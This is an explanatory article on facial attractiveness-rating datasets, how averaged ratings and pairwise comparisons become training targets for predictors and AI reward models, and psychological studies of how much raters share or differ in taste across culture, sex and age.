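# What attractiveness-rating datasets reveal about learning from contested human preferences

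## How attractiveness ratings become a training target

An attractiveness-rating dataset contains photographs of faces and the scores that a group of people gave them. Each score, or attractiveness rating, is a number that one person, the rater, gives one face on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5. It records how the rater responded to the photograph and does not measure the worth of the person shown. Computer scientists have built these datasets since the early 2000s, mostly to train attractiveness predictors, which are models that take a new photograph and output a score. Intended uses include makeup recommendation, photo retouching, cosmetic surgery and the ranking of live video streams.

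Suppose five people rate the same face on a five-point scale and answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is 3.4, a score that none of them gave. The usual set-up trains the model to predict this mean, called the training target, and discards the individual answers. If the same people rate a second face 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the mean is again 3.4. The model then gets the same target for both faces, although the raters nearly agreed about the second and their scores for the first ranged from 2 to 5.

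Some of that spread is carelessness, but a good part of it recurs when the same people rate the same faces again. Attractiveness is a contested preference because people disagree about it and no outside fact settles the matter. Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink (2015), in *The Chicago face database*, asked raters to estimate the age of each person photographed as well as to judge attractiveness. An age estimate can be wrong because the person has an actual age, and averaging many estimates is a good way to get near it, provided they do not all err in the same direction. Attractiveness ratings have no such true value to approach, so their mean only summarizes how a particular group answered, and it may not be the right target for training a model.

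### From photographs to a test score

Dataset builders first choose the faces. For *SCUT-FBP*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2015) gathered 500 portraits of Asian women at the South China University of Technology. They deliberately included a higher share of beautiful faces than in the general population, so that a model would have enough high scores to learn from. Somebody's judgment of attractiveness therefore shaped the dataset before rating began. For *SCUT-FBP5500*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018) expanded the project to 5,500 frontal faces with neutral expressions, most of them from the internet: 2,000 Asian women, 2,000 Asian men, and 750 Caucasian faces of each sex.

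Liang and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, and each rated every face, for a total of 330,000 ratings. A website showed the faces in random order, one demographic group at a time, and repeated about a tenth of them to check consistency. If a volunteer's first and second scores for the repeated faces correlated below 0.7, the volunteer had to rate again.

Dataset builders differ a good deal in what they tell raters the numbers on the scale mean. For LiveBeauty, a dataset of faces from live-streamed video, the supplement to *FPEM* (2025) defines a 4 as an "internet celebrity" appearance with clean makeup or no visible imperfections, and a 1 as messy makeup or several imperfections such as acne scars and wrinkles. In *KurdFace-1000*, Ibrahem and Abdulazeez (2026) deliberately gave raters no guidelines, to preserve the subjectivity of the judgment. Ma and colleagues told the Chicago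 raters to consider each face in relation to others of the same race and gender. A 5 in that dataset is therefore a position within a group, and comparing mean scores between groups can be misleading.

Then the builders average. If r(i, j) is the rating that person i gave face j, and N people rated the face, the label is

y(j) = [r(1, j) + r(2, j) + … + r(N, j)] / N

Liang and colleagues call this average the "ground-truth", the usual machine-learning term for the correct answer a model is checked against. Using many raters is statistically sound because the uncertainty of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. For most faces in SCUT-FBP5500, the standard deviation of the ratings was between 0.6 and 0.7 points, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 with 60 raters, compared with about 0.29 with five. Xie and colleagues made a similar check on the earlier dataset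 by repeatedly splitting their raters into two groups, and found that the two groups' means correlated at 0.966 to 0.973. These figures show that each panel's own average was estimated precisely, but not that an older panel, or one from another country, would produce the same average.

Training is routine. Engineers usually start from a neural network that already recognises objects, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network to reduce the gap (typically the squared gap) between that number and y(j).

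Researchers test the trained model on faces they kept out of training. Liang and colleagues divided their 5,500 faces into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Their best network's scores correlated at 0.90 with the average human ratings of the test faces, with a typical error of 0.30 points. Xie and colleagues had reached a correlation of 0.82 on the smaller dataset.

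A typical rater in SCUT-FBP5500 differed from the panel's average by 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the network, with an error of 0.30, came closer to that average than most of the people who produced it. It had learned to reproduce a view that few of the volunteers held. It scores well because the test compares its predictions only with the mean rating of the same 60 people.

### The main datasets and what they record about raters

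SCUT-FBP5500 remains the standard benchmark, while its 2015 predecessor is mostly of historical interest. The predictor *DisFace3DNet* (October 2026) is trained on the SCUT-FBP5500 mean ratings, and its developers describe its output as an estimate of mean ratings within that dataset's population and rating context. They also train it on scores from an earlier predictor and rough labels from the language model GPT-5.5, so part of the training signal does not come from human raters. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reanalyses the individual ratings in SCUT-FBP5500 because none are missing and because seven of the 60 raters rated all 5,500 faces twice. Little is known about the 60 except that they were young Asian men and women, yet their average ratings are also the labels for the dataset's 1,500 Caucasian faces.

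MEBeauty has a far wider range of faces, about 2,550 of them from six groups (Asian, Black, Caucasian, Hispanic, Indian and Middle Eastern), rated on a scale from 1 to 10. Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, write that approximately 300 people rated each image, but the dataset's own figures don't support this. In the data card for *MEBeauty*, Irina Lebedeva, the dataset's first author, lists 593 raters and 68,868 attractiveness ratings, or about 27 ratings per face (28 counting only the 2,462 images in the current release). Lebedeva also states that the release contains the same ratings as the original, so later collection does not explain the gap. Most likely, 300 was originally the size of the whole panel and somebody later misread it as a figure per image. It is less clear why the panel is now 593, but there is little doubt about the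 number per face.

The average MEBeauty rater scored only about 116 faces, so different faces have different sets of raters. Some raters are more generous than others, so a face's plain mean depends partly on who rated it, a problem SCUT-FBP5500 does not have. Lebedeva's current label removes each rater's general leniency before averaging, which can change a single face's mean by as much as 1.2 points. Even with the same ratings, then, the average depends on how someone chooses to compute it. The correction does not remove a rater's preference for one kind of face, and tracing such preferences to groups of raters would be hard in MEBeauty because gender, ethnicity and age are missing for most of them.

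Psychologists have tended to keep better records of who their raters are, which is evidently feasible, at least when there are few faces. Ma and colleagues built the Chicago Face Database to supply standardised photographs for experiments, starting with 158 Black and White faces. Their 1,087 raters included 516 who reported being White, 117 Asian, 74 Black and 57 Latino, while 233 did not answer. The database has since grown to 597 people in four ethnic groups, with about 25 raters per image. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (August 2026) used it as test data and standardised the ratings within each combination of ethnicity and gender, which suits the instruction the raters had received. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) used the smaller Face Research Lab London Set, which has 102 faces and ratings from 2,513 people whose sex, age and sexual orientation are all on record.

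CelebA holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labeled yes or no on 40 attributes, including "Attractive." A single yes/no label can't record a middling answer or show how much people might have disagreed. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) describes CelebA's faces as predominantly light-skinned and Western, but still uses classifiers based on it and on SCUT-FBP5500, after further training on a more varied dataset.

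For LiveBeauty, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 faces and 200,000 ratings, as described in *FPEM*. An earlier version of the work, *Facial Attractiveness Prediction in Live Streaming* (2025), reports that the panel had 14 women and 6 men, a ratio the researchers chose to match the platform's customers. This is one of the few cases where a dataset's builders asked whose taste the average should represent, and they answered on commercial grounds. Their data cleaning is more troubling. According to the supplement, they discarded any image with a rating more than three points from its most common rating. On a five-point scale, that means the most common rating was at one extreme and at least one person chose the other. They also removed outlying ratings from faces with slightly milder splits. The removals came to 1.72% of all ratings, so they probably had little effect on most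 averages, but they affected the faces people disagreed about most.

KurdFace-1000, from January 2026, has 1,000 faces rated by five Kurdish adults aged 25 to 45. Ibrahem and Abdulazeez built it because existing datasets contain almost no Kurdish faces, and they wanted raters who shared a local standard. They report strong consistency, with all five raters giving the same score to 395 of the faces. Yet Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.35. Both findings could be true if most scores are near the middle of the scale, since five people who usually answer 3 will often agree by chance. Outsiders cannot check this because the dataset is not public.

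| Dataset | Faces | Scale | Ratings per face | Recorded about raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 5,500 | 1–5 | 60 | Age range, gender |
| MEBeauty | about 2,550 | 1–10 | about 27 | Gender, ethnicity and age band, missing for most |
| Chicago Face Database | 597 | 1–7 | about 25 | Gender, race and age, with gaps |
| CelebA | 202,599 | yes/no | one label | No individual ratings |
| LiveBeauty | 10,000 | 1–5 | 20 | Gender |
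| KurdFace-1000 | 1,000 | 1–5 | 5 | Kurdish, aged 25–45 |

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared three attractiveness predictors, one trained on SCUT-FBP5500, one trained on MEBeauty, and one taken from a network that had learned CelebA's "Attractive" label. The first two correlated at 0.92 and 0.75, respectively, with held-out average ratings from their own datasets. When all three scored the same images, their scores correlated with one another at only 0.41 to 0.51. Different raters are one plausible reason, but the datasets also differ in their photographs and in the question raters answered, and these correlations cannot separate the causes. Anyone who uses one of these predictors to measure "attractiveness" is therefore choosing one of several standards that agree only moderately.

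### Pairwise comparisons and reward models

Some dataset builders replace rating scales with pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two faces and picks the more attractive one. For *Predicting Facial Beauty without Landmarks* (2010), Gray, Yu and colleagues collected around 10,000 such choices from 30 people, covering 2,056 women's faces. They reasoned that people use number scales in different ways, that the score for one face can affect the score for the next, and that choosing between two faces is quicker than scoring one.

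A predictor still needs a target for every face, so Gray and colleagues had to turn choices back into scores. They started every face at zero and adjusted all the scores together to minimise a total penalty:

J = sum over comparisons of exp(−(winner's score − loser's score)) + λ × (sum of squared scores)

The first part grows when the face that lost a comparison has the higher score. The second part, weighted by λ, stops the scores from drifting without limit. Gray and colleagues explicitly assumed that people broadly agree about faces, and left differences due to culture, race or education to future work.

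The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, does the same job with an explicit probability. It gives each item one score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A's score − B's score)))

If two faces have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A face that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this resembles the method of Gray and colleagues, but it penalizes surprising choices less. In *Who Loves Virtue as much as He Loves Beauty?*, Gerlach, Danner and colleagues (2020) used a related method, the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both scores after each contest. They computed separate rankings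 for Chinese and German raters, which shows that builders can choose whether to give each face a single score.

The 73% could mean that each rater picks A about three times in four, or that 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. A model with a single score per item treats the two cases alike. When raters disagree, the fitted scores can also depend on which pairs they happened to compare.

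Developers build a reward model by applying this procedure to the outputs of AI systems. Raters compare two answers to the same question, or two images for the same prompt. Developers then train a network to score each output so that the Bradley–Terry formula tends to give the raters' preferred outputs the higher probability of winning. Because the network computes its score from the output, it can score material that no rater has judged, just as an attractiveness predictor can score a new face. Developers use the scores to choose among several outputs or to train another model to produce higher-scoring ones.

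A computer can settle a disagreement about which of two programs runs, but not one about which of two portraits is more appealing. For the portraits, the reward model's developers have to reduce many judgments to one number and decide whose judgments it should represent. Liang and colleagues faced the same choice with their 60 volunteers. The face datasets SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty are useful for studying that choice because they include the individual ratings alongside the averages.

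## How much raters agree, measured by repeated ratings

Suppose one rater gives a face a 2 and another gives it a 4. They may have different tastes, or one of them may have been tired, and an hour later both might have answered 3. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a single round of ratings, however many people take part, because each score combines a person's settled opinion with momentary noise. They can if the same people rate the same faces again. If the two raters again answer 2 and 4, and are similarly consistent on many other faces, their disagreement is stable, but if their new scores bear little relation to the old ones, most of it was noise.

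Liang and colleagues used the repeated faces in SCUT-FBP5500 only to catch careless raters. Someone with unusual but consistent tastes will pass this check. Most of the evidence on how common such people are comes from psychologists, who have asked people to rate whole sets of faces twice.

### Splitting a rating into parts

The usual method treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + face + rater + rater-by-face + residual

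Researchers then estimate how much of the variance in the scores comes from each part.

- Face variance is the spread between the average scores of different faces. It is large when raters prefer the same faces, so it serves as the measure of shared taste.
- Rater variance is the spread in leniency, since some people give higher scores to everyone.
- Rater-by-face variance is the measure of private taste. It is large when people reliably score particular faces higher or lower than the face's average and their own leniency would predict.
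- Residual variance is whatever changes when the same person rates the same face again.

If each rater scores each face only once, researchers cannot separate private taste from the residual.

A rater who gives everyone high scores may find people more attractive, or may just read the scale differently. For the conference poster *Does Beauty Truly Lie in the Eye of the Beholder?*, Tang and Wang had 110 people rate photographs resembling those on dating sites. They attributed 35% to 51% of the variance to the raters and only 6% to 12% to the people pictured, and concluded that beauty is highly subjective. But the larger figures describe differences between raters' average scores, and two raters with very different averages can still rank every face in the same order. The poster reports no repeat ratings, so it is weak evidence about taste.

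Most researchers therefore exclude leniency, which a correlation does automatically. Suppose the remaining variances are 0.30 for face (F), 0.30 for rater-by-face (P) and 0.40 for residual (E).

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | F / (F + P + E) | 0.30 |
| Retest correlation (one rater, two occasions) | (F + P) / (F + P + E) | 0.60 |
| Beholder index | P / (F + P) | 0.50 |
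| Cronbach's alpha for 60 raters | F / (F + (P + E) / 60) | 0.96 |

Two different people's ratings share only the face variance, so they correlate at 0.30. One person's ratings on two occasions also share that person's private taste, which raises the correlation to 0.60. The beholder index is private taste's share of the stable variance, which excludes noise, and here it is exactly half. Cronbach's alpha is the reliability of the panel's average. Averaging over 60 people shrinks the combined variance of private taste and noise from 0.70 to about 0.012 but leaves the face variance at 0.30, so alpha is 0.30 divided by 0.312, or about 0.96.

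If all the parts follow normal distributions, these correlations imply that two raters who score the same two faces will rank them in opposite orders about 40% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise, since even a single rater would reverse their own order on a second occasion about 30% of the time. Without noise, two raters would still disagree on about a third of pairs. A model that perfectly predicted the panel's average would correlate at only about 0.55 with a typical member's scores.

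### Why a reliable average can hide disagreement

The psychologist Lee Cronbach published alpha in 1951 as a measure of the reliability of tests. A longer test is more reliable because the accidents of single questions cancel out. Face researchers borrowed the formula and put raters in the place of questions, so that a larger panel raises alpha even if its members agree no better. When each person rates each face once, and two raters correlate at r on average, a panel of N raters has

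alpha = N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With r at 0.30, ten raters give an alpha of 0.81 and sixty give 0.96. In *Face evaluation*, Todorov, Oh and colleagues (2025) recommend reading alpha as the expected correlation between the averages of two panels of the same size. An alpha of 0.96 therefore means that a second panel of 60 similar people would produce nearly the same averages. Xie and colleagues' comparison of two halves of their panel also measures how repeatable the averages are, and it reveals very little about how well two individual raters agreed.

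Average ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree little. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, tested this with a question on which people have no reason to agree. They asked students how much various celebrities looked like the student's own mother or father. For unfamiliar celebrities, two students' answers correlated at just 0.08 on average, but the alpha for ten students was 0.48. Kramer and colleagues point out that 80 raters with an average correlation of 0.10 would have an alpha of 0.90, which many researchers would report as high agreement. Real preferences show the same gap. In Brielmann and Pelli's *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (2019), which used beauty ratings of images in general, the averages of two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, while two individual raters correlated at 0.40.

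*Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known evidence that people share a standard of beauty. It combined the results of studies published between 1932 and 1999. For adults judging adults of their own ethnicity and culture, Langlois and colleagues found that panel averages had a reliability of 0.90, with similarly high values across ethnic groups and cultures. They concluded that beauty is not simply in the eye of the beholder. But the table that reports the 0.90 also gives the average correlation between two raters as 0.47. Langlois and colleagues explain that they preferred the 0.90 because they wanted to know how raters in general would agree, not how two particular people would.

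The two figures are almost exactly consistent. If the correlation between two raters is 0.47, the formula for alpha gives a panel of ten a reliability of 0.90. The figures differ because the lower one describes individual raters and the higher one describes panel averages. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the lower figure is unsurprising because many of the studies behind it used only two raters. That seems mistaken, since the expected correlation between two raters does not depend on the size of the panel.

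The evidence that people share some taste is strong. If taste were entirely private, two raters' scores would correlate at about zero, far below the meta-analysis's 0.47. *Facial attractiveness*, an older review by evolutionary researchers, puts the typical correlation between two raters at 0.3 to 0.5 and treats this as a sign that people's judgments are more alike than different. Langlois and colleagues also cite experiments in which young infants preferred the faces that adults find attractive. But the meta-analysis can't show how much of taste is private, because a correlation of 0.47 is compatible with either a lot of private taste or a lot of noise, and only repeated ratings can separate the two.

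### Estimates for faces and for art

Johannes Hönekopp made that division between shared and private taste and introduced the beholder index. In *Once more* (2006), he reported three experiments with varied faces and raters, found that private taste was about as powerful as shared taste, and argued that experts had misread alpha as proof of common standards. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, report that his participants rated the same faces a week apart. Shared taste accounted for about 33% of all the variance in their scores, and private taste for about 26%, or 45% if leniency counts as taste. Private taste therefore made up a little under half of the stable variance without leniency and a little over half with it. Kramer and colleagues quote an index of 0.49 and an alpha of 0.95 for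 the first experiment.

Kramer and colleagues got a lower figure. They had students at the University of York rate 200 photographs of celebrities, half of them famous in Britain and half unknown there, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten students rated each of six traits, and each student rated only one, so that a judgment of attractiveness could not influence a judgment of trustworthiness. The students learned only after finishing that they would have to rate the photographs again. For the attractiveness of unfamiliar faces, alpha was 0.93, the retest correlation was 0.78, and the beholder index was 0.31. Shared taste therefore made up 69% of the stable variance. The shared portion was 82% for age, 59% for trustworthiness, 45% for dominance and 18% for resemblance to a parent, so judging attractiveness was more like estimating age than answering a purely personal question. For the familiar celebrities,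 the private share of attractiveness rose to 42%. Ten raters per trait is a very small number for estimating figures like these.

Even a beholder index of 0.31 may be somewhat too high. When students rated the masculinity or femininity of unfamiliar faces, two students' ratings correlated at 0.79, and a student's first and second ratings at 0.87. By the formulas above, private taste should be about 9% of the stable variance, but the beholder index was 21%. A likely reason is that some people use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. They may rank the faces identically, but the gap between their scores varies from face to face, and the variance method counts that variation as private taste. For attractiveness, calculating from the correlations gives about 22% instead of 31%. The beholder index is therefore an imperfect measure of how often people prefer different faces.

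A comparison with art helps show how large these numbers are. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 men's faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract paintings for liking, twice, a week apart. Among the roughly half who rated by their own taste, the beholder index was 0.36 for faces and 0.74 for paintings. This difference mostly reflects taste rather than carelessness, because the women were nearly as consistent about paintings as about faces, with average retest correlations of 0.71 and 0.80. Two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2, but the average rating of the paintings still had an alpha of 0.92, which on its own could be mistaken for wide agreement about abstract art.

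*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated results from an earlier experiment and found a similar order. A typical person's ratings correlated with the average of the other raters at 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. The value for faces is high partly because averaging cancels out the other raters' quirks, so the ratings of two individuals would correlate less well.

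The largest recent estimate comes from older adults. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed ratings by 1,547 Australian twins with a mean age of 45, who had rated faces, scenes and abstract images, some of them more than once. Differences between individuals accounted for 44% of the variance for faces, 69% for abstract images and 35% for scenes. These figures are shares of the total variance, including noise, and they count leniency as an individual difference, so they are not beholder indices. Calculated the same way, the figure for faces is about 36% in the experiment by Leder and colleagues and 45% in Hönekopp's, as Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov report it. Bignardi and colleagues first excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, which reduces the noise and makes the stable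 part look larger.

Bignardi and colleagues also compared the tastes of twins and unrelated people, after averaging each person's repeated ratings to reduce noise. Across the three kinds of image, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins and 0.54 between unrelated people. Genes and a shared upbringing evidently have some effect, but it is small. Even identical twins differ enough in taste that one twin's ratings are a poor substitute for the other's.

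Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, again found shared and private contributions of similar size for facial attractiveness. The beholder indices for faces thus range from roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The index depends on the faces as well as the raters, so these values should not be expected to converge.

### What moves the estimate

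Adding photographs of much older and much younger people to the worked example could double the face variance from 0.30 to 0.60. If nobody's private taste changed, the beholder index would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 and the correlation between two raters would rise from 0.30 to 0.46. If a researcher kept only faces with similar averages and halved the original face variance to 0.15, the index would rise to 0.67. Kramer and colleagues offer their wider range of faces as a reason for their lower result. Their celebrities were between about 20 and 70 years old, while Hönekopp's faces were between 16 and 37, and students tend to agree in rating older faces lower. Leder and colleagues chose half their faces from the upper part of a pretest and half from the lower because a uniform set could exaggerate private taste.

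The same applies to datasets. Xie and colleagues added extra beautiful faces to SCUT-FBP, which probably widened the spread of the average ratings. That would make their raters appear to agree more than they would about a random set of people.

Studies of other judgments partly support the argument. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, found that more diverse face images increased the shared part of judgments such as trustworthiness. But Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, analysed about 700,000 ratings from about 7,000 people and found that more varied, natural photographs increased the variation between raters. Both findings could be right, because varied photographs give people more obvious differences to agree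 on and also more details to react to in their own way. Which effect is stronger for attractiveness probably depends on what varies between the photographs.

Agreement also depends on the wording of the question and the answer options. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their participants to ignore their personal taste and judge how attractive a face was in general. The beholder index for faces fell from 0.36 to 0.27, and the average score rose from 2.97 to 3.79 on the seven-point scale. The averages of the two groups correlated at 0.98 for faces, against 0.64 for paintings, so the women evidently had a fairly clear idea of a common standard for faces. Dataset builders who don't specify whose opinion they want may get a mixture of people's own preferences and their guesses about everyone else's. An earlier version of the work by Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, *Determinants of Shared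 and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023), reports more shared variance with yes/no answers than with multi-point scales. Part of the agreement behind a yes/no label may come from the lack of intermediate answers.

The raters in the smaller experiments were unusually alike. Kramer and colleagues' final sample had 60 students, of whom 53 were women and 57 were White or of partly White descent, with an average age of 19. Leder and colleagues tested heterosexual women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, and showed them only men. People this similar probably agree more than the public does, which would make private taste look smaller. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov found that age was the best predictor of individual differences among the rater characteristics they examined, and students hardly vary in age. Bignardi and colleagues' study of twins is therefore a useful check,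 and its results give no sign that private taste is peculiar to students. In a mixed panel, some taste that looks private may be shared within a group, such as people of one culture or generation, and a beholder index can't separate group taste from private taste.

Kramer and colleagues collected both rounds of ratings in one sitting, so some students may have remembered their first answers, which would look the same in the data as a stable preference. They tried to prevent this by not announcing the second round. A week's gap, as in the experiments by Hönekopp and by Leder and colleagues, is safer, but it shows only that a preference lasts a week. None of these figures would show whether someone's taste changes over several years.

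The studies by Kramer and by Leder and their colleagues used one photograph of each person. The face variance therefore includes the effects of lighting, camera angle and expression, and raters who agree about a flattering picture need not agree about the person in it. Kramer and colleagues asked how attractive the person looked "in this particular photograph", and they note that the choice of photograph strongly influences judgments. To separate the person from the picture, researchers would need several photographs of each person, each rated twice by the same raters. Without them, even a very reliable average describes only how a panel responded to one photograph, and another photograph of the same person might receive quite a different score.

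## How ratings differ between groups of raters

If women rate every face half a point higher than men do, the share of women on the panel affects the average scores but not the order of the faces, provided everyone rates every face. If women and men prefer different faces, it can change the order too. If people within such groups actually shared most of what the beholder index measures as private taste, dataset builders could account for it by averaging each group's ratings separately. Most of the evidence suggests that this would help only modestly, because people of the same culture, sex or age still disagree a good deal.

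### Culture and individual taste

The largest comparison of countries covers first impressions in general. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* analyses 2.6 million ratings that 11,481 adults in 45 countries gave 120 people on 13 traits. Differences between individual raters accounted for about 29% of the variance, individuals' reactions to particular people for another 16%, and country and region for 3.2%. Even if that 3.2% consisted entirely of national tastes in particular faces, separate national averages would capture only about a sixth of the disagreement about particular faces (3.2 of 19.2 percentage points), and the rest would be between people in the same country. A second dataset, with 7,007 raters in 41 countries, showed the same pattern. These percentages are averages over the 13 traits, so those for attractiveness alone could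 be higher or lower.

*Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived across cultures* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found a larger role for culture. The researchers reconstructed what each of 80 young men found attractive in a woman's face. Forty were white Western Europeans and 40 were Chinese, and all reported heterosexual preferences. To limit cross-cultural exposure, the researchers accepted only Europeans with minimal experience of non-Western cultures and Chinese men who had lived in the UK for less than six months.

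Zhan and colleagues generated the faces with a computer model built on 3D scans of 467 people. They started with the average face of a 25-year-old Western European woman and that of a 25-year-old East Asian woman, then applied the same 1,950 sets of random changes in shape and complexion to each, so the two collections differed only in the starting face. Each man rated one collection on a scale from 1 to 9 over two or three days. Half the men in each cultural group rated faces of their own ethnicity, and half rated faces of the other.

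The researchers then worked backwards from the ratings. For each man, and for each of the numbers that define a face, they fitted a straight line:

face parameter = b₁ + b₂ × rating

The slope b₂ is how much the parameter tends to change when the man's rating rises by one point. Suppose one parameter were jaw width (the real parameters combine many points on the face). A man who gave higher ratings to narrower jaws would have a negative slope, and a man to whom jaw width made no difference would have a slope close to zero. Together, a man's 467 slopes for shape and 2,335 for complexion describe the kind of face he finds attractive.

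Most men in both the European and Chinese groups preferred a smaller face and a more prominent forehead than average. The European men tended to prefer poutier mouths and smaller noses, while the Chinese men preferred higher nose bridges, narrower faces and pointier chins. The European men preferred a darker and redder complexion than average, and the Chinese men preferred a lighter one.

Zhan and colleagues next compared each man's preferences with his group's average. There were four groups because each culture rated two kinds of face. The group averages and the individual departures from them explained similar amounts of the variation in preferences. The departures were not just noise, which the researchers estimated separately by resampling each man's ratings. So an average for young European men leaves out roughly as much as it captures. If anything, the comparison exaggerates the effect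 of culture. The researchers measured variation from zero, meaning no preference, so the variation attributed to the group averages includes preferences that men in both cultures shared.

Unsurprisingly, culture mattered more here than in the 45-country comparison. The men were of similar age and the same sex and orientation, which limits individual differences, and the researchers had chosen them because they lacked contact with other cultures. Preferred features also differ from overall scores, since two people can like different noses and still rate most faces similarly.

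In Zhan and colleagues' study, men who rated faces of the other ethnicity kept some of their own culture's preferences. The Europeans' preferences about complexion carried over fully to East Asian faces, while the Chinese men's preference for lighter skin was weaker for European faces. Only Asian raters scored the Caucasian faces in SCUT-FBP5500. A European panel might well have ranked those faces differently, although the study covered only men's ratings of computer-generated women.

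Other researchers have also found broad agreement across cultures, with differences in detail. Zhang, Holzleitner and colleagues (2019), in *A data-driven test for cross-cultural differences in face preferences*, found that Chinese and White British raters used the information in women's faces differently, despite earlier reports of strong agreement. Sano and Kawabata (2025), in *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness*, found that Japanese and American raters' average ratings were positively correlated, but the Japanese raters put more weight on raised eyebrows in men and smaller mouths in women.

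### Sex, age and partner preference

The sex of the person in the photograph seems to affect average ratings more than the rater's sex does. *Women's Faces Are Rated More Attractive than Men's Worldwide* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2026) describes an analysis by Eugen Wassiliwizky and colleagues of 1.5 million ratings by more than 28,500 people. The ratings came from 52 earlier studies covering 76 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Across Cultures Find Women's Faces to Be More Attractive Than Men's*. Women's faces received higher average scores than men's, and women rated other women well above men. Men gave somewhat lower ratings than women overall, but this difference was considerably smaller and varied between cultures.

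Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, looked at both sex and age. They used photographs of 462 people and a second version of each made with a beauty filter, software that smooths the skin and reshapes features such as the eyes, nose and chin. Each of 2,748 participants rated ten images on a seven-point scale, and nobody saw both versions of the same person. Men gave women's faces lower scores than women did, with or without the filter. Both sexes gave men's unfiltered faces similar scores, but men gave the filtered ones lower scores than women did.

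The rater's age made no significant difference on its own, but older faces generally got lower scores, and older raters marked them down less than younger raters did. A panel aged 18 to 27, like the one behind SCUT-FBP5500, will therefore probably rank older people lower than a panel of all ages would.

Sano and Kawabata's first experiment seems to show much larger differences. They had 173 Japanese adults rate 400 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, with about 43 raters per face. The average ratings from men and women correlated at only 0.605, and those from people over and under 40 at 0.497. But averages from small panels would not match perfectly even if the groups had identical tastes. The formula for alpha gives the correlation to expect between two random panels of about 21 people each:

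| If two raters of the same sex correlate at | Two random panels would correlate at | To produce 0.605, a man and a woman must correlate at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

A correlation between two groups' average ratings is hard to interpret without the correlation between random panels of the same size. If random panels correlate much more strongly than men's and women's averages do, men and women differ substantially in taste. If the two correlations are similar, a man and a woman agree almost as much as two men do, and individual differences and noise account for most of the mismatch between the averages.

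The ratings for the Face Research Lab London Set could be used to compare groups of raters. DeBruine and Jones (2017) published the photographs, which date from April 2012. The statistical software package faux includes a copy of the ratings, called *faceratings*. Its documentation lists 256,326 ratings, one of each of the 102 faces by each of the 2,513 raters, who were aged 17 to 90. The data include the raters' sex, age and sexual orientation, so a researcher could compare, for example, women who prefer men with women who prefer women, and then with random panels of the same size. Because everyone rated the same photographs, the choice of pictures could not explain a difference between the groups.

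The London ratings do not include the raters' ethnicity or country, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement is cultural. Because each person rated each face only once, we also cannot separate personal taste within a group from noise. Raters scored faces from much less to much more attractive than average, and they may have had different ideas of the average.

The norms in *Attractiveness of Human Faces* include separate figures for raters grouped by sex, sexual orientation and age. More dataset builders could publish such figures if they recorded these traits. They could also reweight the groups to match a chosen population, though the reweighted figures would not show how much raters within each group disagree.

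### Change over time

Older raters may give older faces higher ratings because of their own age or because they formed their tastes in another period. A single round of ratings can't separate these explanations or show whether ratings collected in 2018 would have the same average today.

The fashion industry provides some indirect evidence. In *Cultural evolution of beauty standards*, Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 793,199 records of models' work in fashion shows, advertisements, magazine covers and editorials from 2000 to 2024. Their earlier preprint, *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025), reports that the share of female models who were not White rose from 13% in 2011 to 44% in 2024. It also reports that the standard deviation of female models' hip measurements doubled from about 2 to 4 centimetres, while the average barely changed.

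Most of that extra variation came from a small number of plus-size models, who rose from almost none to about 1% of the total. The middle half of the distribution stayed much the same, and the gap in estimated body fat between American models and young American women remained at about 20 percentage points. Both the average and the spread are needed to see that variety increased while the typical model changed little. From 2017 to 2024, the odds of being plus-size were on average 4.5 times as high for non-White models as for White ones.

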